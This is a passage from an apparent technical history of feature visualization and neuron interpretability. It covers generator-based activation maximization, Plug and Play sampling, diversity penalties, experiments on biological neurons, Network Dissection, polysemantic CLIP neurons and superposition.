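The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the starting image already contains some structure and context. With center-biased regularization alone, the search for the "milk can" neuron produced a single milk can with no setting. When the search started from an average of 15 photographs, which contained a blurry brown surface, it produced a milk can on a table. The network may have learned about tables, since the search turned the brown blur into one, but the blur came from the photographs.

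The released code was enough to repeat only part of the work. Nguyen and colleagues included the ten average images for "bell pepper" and "movie theater" but not the program that computes them, which they considered easy to write from the description.

The method did not become the standard way to reveal a neuron's facets. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reported that starting from varied photographs "had limited success". In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues used almost the same words about the whole group of methods for making the pictures more diverse, including their own.

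### Which of the three claims the paper refutes

The paper refutes the claim that one image is enough to show what a class neuron responds to. An image of rows of fruit would not lead anyone to guess that the "grocery store" neuron also fires for a storefront. This range is not very surprising, since the neuron is trained to respond to everything with its label. The copy of CaffeNet that Nguyen and colleagues used includes the correct label among its top five predictions for about 80% of test photographs, which would be difficult if each class neuron responded to only one kind of picture. The photographs alone could have shown that the neuron is multifaceted, but the synthetic pictures add some evidence about which properties of each kind affect its response.

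The one-peak claim also fails for some class neurons. The "ostrich" neuron is the clearest case, because blends of two photographs led to one scene or the other. The differently coloured peppers are less convincing. Wei and colleagues had found that large changes of colour can have almost no effect on a network's response, so red and green peppers may lie on one ridge rather than two peaks. The whole peppers from the blending test had inconsistent colours, as one would expect on a ridge. Nguyen and colleagues did not report how strongly each picture activated its neuron, so it is unclear whether the facets are peaks of similar height or some are much lower.

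The one-concept claim still holds for class neurons. A cashier, a storefront and a row of artichokes look nothing alike, but they all belong to a grocery store, and Nguyen and colleagues described the pictures of a class neuron as different facets of a single concept. In fc6 and fc7, they found neurons for which the one-concept claim is in doubt, although the one-peak claim held up surprisingly well. The turtle neuron, for example, produced nearly the same picture from very different starting images, and they could not determine whether it detects one thing or several.

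## 2016 to 2025: Learned image generators and methods that force variety

Total variation, jitter and the other priors of 2015 and early 2016 were rules that researchers wrote by hand, and photographs have far more regularities than anyone has written down. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) instead used a second neural network that had learned to generate realistic images, and searched only among the images it could produce. The results looked much more like photographs than earlier ones. But searches for the same neuron still tended to end at the same kind of picture, and producing varied pictures required further changes to the method.

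### Searching the input of a generator

The drawing network, called a generator, takes in a code of 4,096 numbers and outputs an image. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained it to reverse part of CaffeNet. They ran photographs through CaffeNet as far as fc6, the first fully connected layer, and trained the generator to reconstruct each photograph from its 4,096 activations there. Training rewarded the generator for matching the photograph's pixels, for producing similar activations in CaffeNet, and for making images that a third network, trained alongside it to tell generated images from real ones, classified as real.

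To visualize a neuron $h$, the program keeps the weights of both the generator $G$ and the classifier fixed and looks for the code

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y}\;\Big(\Phi_h\big(G(y)\big) - \lambda \lVert y \rVert\Big)$$

where $\Phi_h(G(y))$ is the neuron's activation on the generated image. A small penalty, $\lambda = 0.005$, worked best. The program also keeps each number in the code between zero and three times its standard deviation on real photographs, which improved the images substantially.

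Apart from the penalty, the gradient that the search follows is

$$\left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial y}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_x \Phi_h(x), \qquad x = G(y)$$

The right-hand factor is the pixel gradient that earlier methods used, and the left-hand factor limits it to changes the generator can produce. An image of 227 by 227 pixels has 154,587 colour values, but the generator has only 4,096 inputs, so its images lie on a surface of at most 4,096 dimensions in the space of all such images. The noisy patterns that excite neurons in an unrestricted search lie mostly off that surface.

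The results depended on which code the search used. With generators that reversed convolutional layers, the search produced repeated fragments, much as searching over pixels had. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that each number in such a code controls only a small area, so nothing in the code determines whether the picture shows one robin or four. Each number in the fc6 code, by contrast, affects the whole image.

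They chose the settings that gave the best pictures, and found no correlation between how recognizable a picture was and how strongly it activated the neuron. Realism therefore can't be used to measure how well a picture describes a neuron.

### What the generator adds

Nguyen and colleagues argued that if the picture for the "lawn mower" neuron contains grass, we should be more confident that the neuron responds to grass, since nothing in the search favors features that don't raise the activation. This reasoning is sound for a search over pixels but weaker for a search through a learned generator. The generator learned from photographs in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it may draw the two together whether or not the neuron responds to both. *Feature Visualization* notes more generally that with a learned prior, it may be unclear what came from the network under study.

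Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training three new classifiers, each with 2,000 classes. Half the classes contained ordinary ImageNet photographs. The other half contained altered copies, which were cut into quarters and reassembled in random order for the first classifier, had their colour channels swapped for the second, and were blurred for the third. They then visualized the neurons of all three classifiers with the same generator. The pictures for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, wrong colours and washed-out detail. They would have looked normal if the generator had imposed normal layout, colour and sharpness.

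So the generator can produce unnatural images when a neuron responds strongly to them. But these neurons were trained to distinguish blurred birds from sharp ones of the same species. An ordinary "brambling" neuron may respond almost equally to a sharp and a slightly soft bird. In that case the generator determines how sharp the picture is, just as the average photograph determined the background in the "grocery store" work.

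In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues took five classes whose generated pictures lacked a normal view of the object (a school bus, for example, was half out of the frame). They moved the photographs that showed a standard view into five new classes and retrained the network on all 1,005 classes. The neurons for the new classes produced whole buses with wheels and terriers standing on four legs, so the generator had already been able to draw these. Standard views made up only 2% of the "school bus" photographs and 4% of those for "Irish terrier", compared with 31% for "table lamp" and 49% for "brambling", two classes whose original pictures had looked normal. An odd-looking picture may therefore indicate that a neuron responds to varied inputs.

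The pictures also changed as a network trained, although the generator stayed the same. For the "swimming trunks" neuron, early pictures showed people against blue sea, and the trunks appeared only at around 300,000 training steps. This is fairly good evidence that the main content comes from the neuron.

The generator's pictures were worse for networks whose design differed more from CaffeNet's, and it drew the faces of people and animals badly even for CaffeNet's own hidden neurons. A poor picture of a face neuron could therefore be due to the generator, and the pictures for two networks could differ even if their neurons don't.

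### From the best image to a sample of images

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, reproduced the generator method and found that it often produced the same picture from different random starting points. For the neuron that detects cardoons, a relative of the artichoke, every picture was a close-up of one or two plants against a green background. The nine training photographs that activated the neuron most strongly were similar, but randomly chosen cardoon photographs were much more varied.

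Nguyen and colleagues had accidentally found one way to get more varied images when they tried to make art by exciting two neurons at once. Adding the two activations let one neuron dominate, so they also penalized the difference between them. Combining "American lobster" with "candle" gave people eating a lobster from a plate, and "prison" with "candle" gave a prison seen from outside at night. The second neuron had pushed the search towards scenes that also excite the first, but that a search using only the first would not have reached.

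The Plug and Play method changes the goal. It draws samples from the distribution of images that belong to a class, which by Bayes' rule is

$$p(x \mid y) \;\propto\; p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

Erhan and colleagues had contrasted sampling with maximizing in 2009, but their sampling worked only on networks that could themselves generate images. Here $p(x)$ comes from a separate model, so the classifier can be any network. Each step adds three terms to the current image:

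$$\Delta x = \epsilon_1\, \nabla_x \log p(x) \;+\; \epsilon_2\, \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x) \;+\; \epsilon_3\, z$$

The $\epsilon_1$ term makes the image more like images in general, the $\epsilon_2$ term makes it more like the chosen class, and the last term adds noise, with $z$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. Earlier methods are special cases. A search with no prior has $\epsilon_1 = \epsilon_3 = 0$, and a penalty on the norm amounts to assuming that $p(x)$ is a Gaussian centred on the average image.

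Nobody can compute $p(x)$ for real photographs, but the method needs only the gradient of its logarithm. A denoising autoencoder supplies an estimate. If $R(x)$ is the output of a network trained to remove noise of variance $\sigma^2$, then for small $\sigma$

$$\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

An example with a single number, drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $s^2$, shows why. The best guess at its clean value is $R(x) = x\,s^2/(s^2+\sigma^2)$, so the right-hand side equals $-x/(s^2+\sigma^2)$. As $\sigma$ shrinks, this approaches $-x/s^2$, the exact gradient, so denoising moves an input towards more probable ones.

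Applied to pixels, this gave blurry images that hardly changed over hundreds of steps. The version that worked best applies it to the generator's code $h$:

$$\Delta h = \epsilon_1\big(R_h(h) - h\big) \;+\; \epsilon_2\, \nabla_h \log C_c\big(G(h)\big) \;+\; \epsilon_3\, z$$

Here $C_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. To compute $R_h$, the program generates an image from a code and runs that image through CaffeNet to get a second code.

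The variety in Nguyen and colleagues' samples depended mainly on the learned prior, not on the added noise. They got their best results with almost no noise ($\epsilon_3 = 10^{-17}$) and a small weight on the prior ($\epsilon_1 = 10^{-5}$). When they set $\epsilon_1$ to zero, the process got stuck on one picture of a planetarium, and when they made it too large, the process drifted to images that contained no planetarium.

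Using log probability probably also helps. Once the classifier gives a class a probability of 0.97, the gradient of that class's own score is scaled down to 3% of its full strength, so it barely pushes the image towards a higher score. The samples show images that are enough for the network to recognize a cardoon, which is a wider set than the images that activate the neuron most.

The samples were still less varied than photographs. On a measure of similarity between images of the same class, they averaged 0.23, compared with 0.10 for real ImageNet images.

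Nguyen and colleagues also applied the method to a hidden channel that earlier work had labelled a face detector. The samples included human faces from several angles, masks, dogs' faces, and houses whose windows resembled eye sockets. All of these plausibly fit the concept of a face-like arrangement, but a picture of a face alone would not have suggested the houses. However, they selected samples by how far the channel's activation exceeded that of the other channels at the same position, so the houses may not have come close to the channel's own maximum.

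### Fixing the frequencies

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) aimed to make realistic images without a generator, so that there would be no doubt about which network was responsible for what appeared in them. Any image is a sum of waves of brightness, each with a frequency, a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). Experiments on human vision had found that people recognize objects mainly from the phases.

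*Feature Visualization* had already searched over waves instead of pixels, with low frequencies boosted. Fel and colleagues found that on newer networks the results still contained far more fine detail than photographs do. They therefore fixed every magnitude at its average over ImageNet and let the search change only the phases:

$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_{\varphi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big], \qquad r = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,|\mathcal{F}(x)|$$

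Here $\mathcal{F}$ converts an image to waves and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ converts it back, $\mathcal{L}$ is the activation, and $\tau$ is a random crop with a little added noise. An image's squared norm is proportional to the sum of its squared magnitudes, so fixing the magnitudes also fixes the norm. This is in effect a much stricter version of the 2009 constraint, which limited the sum but let the search put all of it into fine detail.

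Fel and colleagues made pictures for 500 class neurons in each of three networks and tested them on six other classifiers. One of the three networks was a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. The other classifiers recognized 48% to 84% of the pictures made for it, compared with 25% to 62% of those made with the method from *Feature Visualization*.

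In a test on another transformer, random crops and noise made the pictures more like photographs but lowered the average activation from 11.7 to about 5. The published pictures are therefore far from the strongest stimuli the method can find. Fel and colleagues also acknowledged that an informative picture may have to depart from natural frequencies. The method allows only as much fine detail as an average photograph contains, which may be too little for a neuron that responds to very fine stripes.

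### Matching and sampling real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image whose activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of reference images, instead of maximizing the neuron's activation. For a class neuron, the references are photographs of the class; for a hidden neuron, they are the image patches that activate it most. For each channel, the program sorts the activations at all positions, does the same for the references, and reduces the squared differences between the two lists. Sorting ignores where a pattern occurs but not how often, so an image that repeats a pattern such as an eye too many times no longer scores well. For hidden neurons, the program also weights each activation by its estimated contribution to the neuron, to keep out background that merely tends to appear with the feature.

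They compared VITAL with MACO, the method of Fel and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of class pictures that the visualized network classified correctly, and the percentage classified correctly by CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text.

| Network | MACO, own network | VITAL, own network | MACO, CLIP | VITAL, CLIP | Real photographs, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 29.4 | 99.9 | 12.9 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
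| ConvNeXt | 66.1 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 63.5 | 65.7 |
| ViT-L-16 | 44.3 | 99.8 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 64.8 |
| ViT-L-32 | 24.9 | 89.6 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 65.8 |

MACO does much worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues, where other classifiers recognized at least 82% of the pictures made for a ResNet. The networks and image sizes differed, which suggests MACO's results depend heavily on the setup. VITAL's high scores are less surprising because it copies the statistics of photographs of the right class.

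For a neuron with several facets, matching an average of the references can bring back the mixture problem. Suppose a channel that detects storefronts has sorted activations of 10, 10, 0, 0 on half of the "grocery store" photographs and 0, 0, 0, 0 on the rest. The average is 5, 5, 0, 0, so the search's target becomes a half-strength storefront, which matches neither kind of photograph. Görgün and colleagues also tried drawing the references from clusters, which could avoid this problem.

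In some networks, though, poor pictures may result from the choice of what to excite rather than from a weak image prior. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, took the six neurons that contributed most to a classifier's decision and used MACO to excite them together. ResNet-50 gave the resulting image the original label 92% of the time, but a vision transformer did so only 11% of the time. The transformer's figure rose to 99% when they kept the same image prior but replaced its neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features from a long learned list.

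Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, returned to sampling, with a more general argument against single optima. The most probable image under a distribution can be unlike anything typical of it. If every pixel varies randomly around grey, for instance, the single most probable image is plain grey, and no sample ever looks like that. They proposed that an explanation should be the distribution closest to natural images whose average activation $s(x)$ reaches a chosen level. The solution is

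$$q_\beta(x) \;\propto\; p(x)\,\exp\big(\beta\, s(x)\big)$$

where a higher level requires a larger $\beta$. Take two equally common patterns that give a neuron activations of 1 and 0.9, as in the earlier example of a neuron with two peaks. With $\beta = 5$, they make up 62% and 38% of the samples, and a handful of pictures will usually show both. With $\beta = 50$, the weaker pattern's share falls below 1%. Activation maximization is the limit as $\beta$ grows without bound, where the weaker pattern disappears completely.

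Zhou and colleagues draw the samples with a diffusion model, a generator that starts from noise and removes it step by step. At each step, the program estimates the finished image and adjusts it slightly towards a higher activation. They applied this to 100 features that were extracted from the vision network DINOv3 with a method related to the sparse autoencoder. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. The average rating was 2.92, compared with 1.92 for MACO at a similar activation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prior may favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural ones that matter to the network.

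### Penalizing similarity

*Feature Visualization* had taken a more direct route to variety in 2017, with no generator and no sampling. It optimizes several images at once and adds a penalty for being alike. To compare images, it first computes a table of how strongly each pair of channels in a layer is active at the same positions:

$$G_{i,j} = \sum_{x,y} \text{layer}_n[x,y,i]\cdot\text{layer}_n[x,y,j]$$

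This table, the Gram matrix, comes from work on copying artistic styles. The sum runs over all positions, so moving a pattern across the image hardly changes it, and the search can't satisfy the penalty just by shifting the same picture sideways. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between these tables, summed over all pairs of images $a$ and $b$:

$$D = -\sum_{a \neq b} g_a \cdot g_b, \qquad g_a = \frac{G_a}{\lVert G_a \rVert}$$

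Here $G_a$ is the table for image $a$, written out as one long list of numbers. The program maximizes $D$ together with the activations.

For one channel of an ImageNet classifier, ordinary optimization produced eyes under downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the channel responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the channel broadly confirmed this, and included a spoon with a similar colour and texture. The extra images made the description of the channel more accurate by ruling out details it doesn't need. For a channel in a higher layer, optimization with the diversity term produced several kinds of ball, and for another it produced cats, foxes and cars.

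In the article, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert warned that the pressure to differ can add unrelated things, such as eyes, to the images. It may also divide a neuron's inputs unnaturally. In the ball example, it did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls.

A small calculation shows how far this can go. Let a neuron's activation be $\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the image and the neuron's only peak. Optimize two images at once, measure their similarity by the cosine of the angle between them, and give the diversity term a weight of $\lambda$. If the images move apart symmetrically, the program maximizes

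$$2\cos\theta - 2\lambda\cos 2\theta$$

For $\lambda$ above 0.25, the maximum is at $\cos\theta = 1/(4\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the images end up 67 degrees apart, each at 83% of the peak activation. The method returns two clearly different pictures even though the neuron has only one peak. Such pictures are evidence of how much an image can vary and still activate a neuron strongly. To claim separate peaks, one would have to remove the penalty and check that each image stays in place as optimization continues.

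In 2018, Cadena and colleagues studied which changes to an image a neuron tolerates by searching for batches of images that all excite it strongly but differ from one another as much as possible. Even in early layers, they found neurons that responded almost equally well to a striped pattern wherever its stripes fell, much like complex cells in the cat's visual cortex.

### Living neurons

An experimenter can't compute the gradient of a living neuron's firing rate, but can search for effective images without gradients. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, evaluated a method that does this by combining an image generator with a genetic algorithm. The experimenter records the neuron while the animal views a set of generated images, and the algorithm recombines and alters the codes of the most effective images to make the next set. The method had already produced strong stimuli for neurons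 in the visual cortex of macaques. Xiao and Kreiman ran it on artificial neurons to test it more systematically than recording time in an animal allows.

*Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* describes similar experiments using a generator that reverses CaffeNet's fc6 layer, as in the 2016 work. This generator can also draw combinations of curves, spots and colours that don't resemble any particular object, so it doesn't force every cell to look like an object detector.

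The other solution is to train an artificial network to predict the neuron's responses and follow that network's gradient. Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, did this for V4, a middle stage of visual processing in monkeys. When they showed the synthesized images to the animals, the targeted recording sites fired above their naturally occurring levels. This is strong evidence that such images reflect something real about the cells, since the model could have been wrong about images so unlike its training images.

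But Berkes and Wiskott had treated an activation far above the usual range as a warning that the optimum might not describe how the neuron normally behaves. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), for example, an optimized image raised the predicted response of a face-selective brain area about four times as much as a photograph of a face did. That figure comes from a model of the brain and a single photograph, and the paper cautions that the model may not be processing the image as a face in any everyday sense.

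Other recordings are more direct evidence against describing a cell by one image. *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina* reports measurements of the small change to an image that would most increase a retinal cell's response. For some cells, this change varied systematically with the starting image, as it does for a second-layer artificial neuron. The paper concludes that a single most exciting stimulus can't summarize what such a cell does.

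*Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* reports that one neuron in the visual cortex may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The paper raises the possibility that such neurons detect a smaller feature that recurs across all three objects and that people overlook when they see whole scenes. Nguyen and colleagues had faced the same choice between unrelated triggers and a shared feature with the turtle neuron and its rounded outlines.

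*Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* directly tests how much a single optimal image leaves out. The researchers showed awake mice 5,100 photographs from ImageNet while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, and trained a network to predict the responses. They used this model to synthesize varied images that should all excite a given neuron, then tested the images on that same neuron. In bipartite invariance, one part of the receptive field requires a fixed pattern, while the other accepts a texture in any position. A single best image would show both parts without revealing that one of them can vary.

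The researchers also analysed data on which of the neurons connect to each other. Neurons that received input through a connection tolerated more variation than the neurons that sent it, much as tolerance grows from layer to layer in an image classifier.

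## 2017 to 2022: Neurons that respond to unrelated things

By 2016, researchers had found hidden neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as dogs and flowers, but they hadn't established whether each neuron had several triggers or one that they had overlooked. Over the next few years, researchers measured how many hidden neurons match a labelled concept, found clearer examples of neurons that mix concepts, and proposed a theory of why such neurons form.

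### Scoring neurons against labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a score instead of a person's judgement of pictures. They combined several image collections in which people had marked what appears where, usually pixel by pixel. The labels include 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 object parts and smaller numbers of materials, textures and colours.

The method treats each channel as if its job were to mark out one concept in an image:

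1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the image and mark the pixels where it is above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels $M$ with the pixels $L$ that people labelled.

The score is the intersection over union, added up over the whole collection:

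$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}$$

The score is 1 if the two regions coincide and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues counted a channel as a detector for a concept if its score was above 0.04.

The 0.04 threshold is low. If the marked and labelled regions are the same size, only about 8% of each has to overlap. But high scores are hard to reach. If a channel marks 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5% of them, the score is only 0.1 even when every marked pixel is correct. A channel that passes therefore responds preferentially to the concept but may miss most instances of it. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks they compared.

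Human raters also checked the labels for a version of AlexNet trained to recognize scenes. They saw 15 images per channel, with the most active regions highlighted, and decided whether a given phrase described most of those regions. In the last convolutional layer, they agreed with descriptions from an earlier study for 194 of the 256 channels (76%), which were counted as interpretable. The automatic label also fit 71% of those 194, or about 54% of the layer. In the first layer, the automatic labels fit only 37% of the interpretable channels, because the collection had too few labels for simple patterns.

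A match doesn't show that a channel detects only one concept. One channel can pass the threshold for several concepts, and Bau and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring label. A channel that fires for both cats and cars could count as a cat detector, and the raters could approve the label if most of the highlighted regions showed cats. The published examples include a channel that responds to horses and dogs, and another that responds to white ellipsoids and jets.

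### Rotating the axes of a layer

Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013 that random mixtures of neurons seemed as meaningful as individual neurons. If so, replacing all the neurons in a layer with random mixtures should leave about as many detectors as before.

Bau and colleagues tested this on the same layer of 256 channels. They multiplied its list of activations $f(x)$ by a random rotation $Q$, which turns the axes of the space without changing any lengths or angles. Each new axis is a mixture of all the channels, with a typical weight of 1/16. The rotation loses no information, because the rest of the network, $g$, can undo it first:

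$$g\big(Q^{\top} Q f(x)\big) = g\big(f(x)\big)$$

The rotated network therefore classifies every image exactly as the original does, but it has detectors for 80% fewer concepts. Rotating the axes only part of the way reduces the number by less.

This is strong evidence that the neurons in that layer are special directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer account of the method, also concludes that neurons are significantly more interpretable than one would expect arbitrary axes to be. The result is compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues saw, because the top images for a random direction can look alike even if the direction matches no labelled concept. In the experience reported in *Feature Visualization*, random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do, which is consistent with both findings.

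Training can also affect how well neurons line up with concepts. Bau and colleagues trained a version of the network with batch normalization, a step that rescales each layer's activations during training. This version was about as accurate as the original (50.5% against 50.0%) but had far fewer detectors. They suspected that rescaling makes it easier for training to rotate the axes.

### The neuron for cats and cars

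The best-known neuron that mixes concepts is channel 55 of mixed4e, a layer of InceptionV1, which responds to cats and cars. *Feature Visualization* presented it in 2017, after optimization with a diversity term, which favors images that differ from one another, produced cats, foxes and cars. The article suggested that neurons are "not necessarily the right semantic units" for understanding a network.

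The article shows these pictures beside photographs that excite the channel, and each makes up for a weakness in the other. The reward for variety can add irrelevant things to a synthetic picture, so the pictures alone might have exaggerated the mixture. The photographs on their own would be ambiguous too, because the cats and cars in them might share some detail that nobody noticed, like the grass in the nine photographs that Zeiler and Fergus examined.

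In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) concluded that the neuron responds to "cat or car", not to a detail the two share, such as a resemblance between a cat's eyes and a car's headlights. They based this on the synthetic images, which show distinct parts of each.

The pictures don't show whether the neuron adds up the evidence for cats and cars or takes the larger of the two. Showing it a cat and a car together would test this. The activation would rise well above its level for either one alone if the neuron adds the evidence, but would hardly change if it takes the larger.

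In 2020, Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the first mention of the phenomenon in the machine learning literature to an example in the supplement of the 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. It adds that Geoffrey Hinton had discussed the possibility in 1981, and that neuroscientists call the phenomenon mixed selectivity.

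Polysemantic neurons make it hard to understand a network through its weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships, and one can't examine them separately.

### From single neurons to combinations

Some researchers responded by studying combinations of neurons instead of single neurons. A layer has infinitely many possible combinations, so they had to choose which to study. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) used the ones that occur when the network processes real photographs. The article compares neurons to letters, which convey much less than the words they form.

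To make an atlas, the program runs a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1. For each photograph, it records the activations of all the channels in one layer at one random position. A method called UMAP, which resembles t-SNE, places similar lists of activations close together on a flat map. The program then lays a grid over the map, averages the lists in each cell, and synthesizes an image for each average $v$. If $h$ is the list of activations that the synthetic image produces at a given position, the program maximizes

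$$\frac{(h \cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert)^{n}} = (h \cdot v)\,\cos^n\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $h$ and $v$. The first factor on the right rewards strong activation. The second favours images that excite the neurons in the right proportions, with little activity in the others.

In a middle layer, the resulting map has areas for animal heads, fur, legs, water, text, people and fruit. It can also show how the network combines such elements. For example, windows, cranes and water all support the class "fireboat", although windows alone support "streetcar" more strongly.

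An atlas contains only combinations that occur in the sampled photographs, and averaging can blend different combinations that fall into the same cell. The atlas also doesn't show which neurons are polysemantic, because it doesn't visualize them individually.

### A car feature spread over dog neurons

Olah and colleagues returned to single neurons in 2020, this time also studying the weights between them. They called a group of connected features a circuit. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), this early work laid the foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms.

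After thousands of hours of looking at neurons, Olah and colleagues believed that most of them were understandable. Their most thorough example was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that detect curves, each at a different angle. Tests with synthetic images, photographs and artificial drawings of curves all supported this description. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next angle started. The incoming weights showed how the neurons detected curves, and later neurons used their output to detect circles and spirals. The researchers also set weights by hand to make artificial curve detectors, which behaved much like the originals.

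They acknowledged that even this evidence couldn't fully exclude a rare second trigger, but it did show that any other trigger must be uncommon or weak. Researchers have tested few other neurons in this history as thoroughly.

The same article also gives a contrasting example. In layer mixed4c, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The weights into the next layer spread this car feature over several neurons that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, and that layer has no equally pure car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons for more important tasks.

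A small example shows how two neurons can carry three features. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the presence of two breeds of dog, and let $c$ be the presence of a car, each either 0 or 1. Suppose the neurons compute

$$a = d_1 + c, \qquad b = d_2 + c$$

The first breed alone gives activations $(a, b) = (1, 0)$, the second gives $(0, 1)$, and a car gives $(1, 1)$. A neuron in the next layer can recover the car with $\max(0,\, a + b - 1)$ and the first breed with $\max(0,\, a - b)$. If both breeds appear at the same position, they also give $(1, 1)$ and the next layer would wrongly detect a car, so the scheme works well only if the features rarely occur together.

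The pure car neuron in mixed4c shows that the network could already tell cars from dogs before it mixed them. Olah and colleagues therefore thought that polysemantic neurons were "in some sense, deliberate". The explanation relies on a reading of the weights in one circuit. These weights can show that car information reaches the dog neurons, but not that training put it there to save space. In 2026, researchers disputed the interpretation of these examples.

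### Neurons that respond to pictures and words

Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, which had learned from images on the internet and their captions. Some neurons on its vision side respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and written words, much as the Halle Berry cell does. OpenAI, which built CLIP, describes a neuron that responds to a spider, the word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to the television series *Friends* and fires for Jennifer Aniston.

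Like the Halle Berry cell, these neurons are strong evidence against the one-image claim. Whether they violate the one-concept claim depends on how broad a concept can be. Goh and colleagues compared them to topics that group associated things.

Researchers examined a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer of one CLIP model. They judged 38 interpretable, nine polysemantic with interpretable facets, and three not yet interpretable. They gave a 95% confidence interval of 64% to 88% for the interpretable share, and the same calculation gives about 7% to 29% for the polysemantic share. These ranges account only for sampling error, not for differences in how broadly judges define a concept.

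For a few neurons, Goh and colleagues also examined weaker activations. They labelled about 650 images that excited a "Donald Trump" neuron to different degrees. Of the images that activated it above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% were related to Trump. Pictures of associates such as Mike Pence excited the neuron less.

One neuron's strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national symbols, with the word "Ghana" highest of all. At medium activation levels, which were much more common, it responded mostly to people of African descent. Someone who saw only the images that activated it most strongly would miss what usually activated it.

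*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* also notes that this analysis, which shows what kinds of image produce a given activation, can miss rare kinds of image that barely activate the neuron, because other images with activations near zero vastly outnumber them.

Not every concept has its own neuron. CLIP can often recognize that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, but OpenAI found no San Francisco neuron and no simple combination of neurons for "California" and "city". OpenAI suggested that the information might be encoded as a direction in the model's activations or in some more complicated structure.

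### Steering the picture towards one facet

A single synthetic image of a CLIP neuron might show a face, some text, or a confusing mixture of both. Starting from different photographs or rewarding variety can separate these facets, but the researcher doesn't control which ones appear. Goh and colleagues developed faceted feature visualization, which lets the researcher ask for a particular kind of image, such as a face, a logo, text, a building or a natural scene.

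They first collected images of the chosen kind and trained a linear classifier to distinguish them from ordinary photographs, using the activations of an early layer. Call this classifier's weights $w$. Let $g(x)$ be the activations of the early layer for image $x$, and let $f$ be the rest of the computation up to the neuron of interest. The program then maximizes

$$f(g(x)) + w^{\top}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

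where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term is the neuron's ordinary activation. In the second, each early activation is multiplied by its effect on the neuron, which gives an estimate of its contribution. The classifier's weights then reward contributions that are typical of the chosen kind of image and penalize the others.

In the objective that Goh and colleagues used, an early channel for noses adds nothing extra if it has no effect on the neuron. Maximizing $f(g(x)) + w^{\top}g(x)$ instead would reward any face-like activity, even activity that doesn't influence the neuron. They reported that their version produced far better pictures.

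The formula becomes clearer if $f$ is linear, so that $f(a) = \sum_j v_j a_j$. The gradient is then just $v$, and the whole objective reduces to

$$\sum_j (1 + w_j)\,v_j\,a_j$$

This closely resembles the masked score that Wei and colleagues used in 2015 to draw two versions of an orange. Their mask switched each hidden neuron on or off, whereas here $1 + w_j$ scales each contribution up or down. In a real network $f$ isn't linear, so the contributions change as the image changes.

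The method can visualize a neuron's response to a particular facet, such as text or faces, but a researcher first has to think of the facet and collect images for it. A researcher who didn't suspect that a cat neuron also responds to cars would not use the method to look for cars.

### Five features in two dimensions

In 2020, superposition was an explanation for a pattern seen in one trained network, whose true features nobody knew. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built tiny networks whose features they had defined themselves, so they could see what happened to each one.

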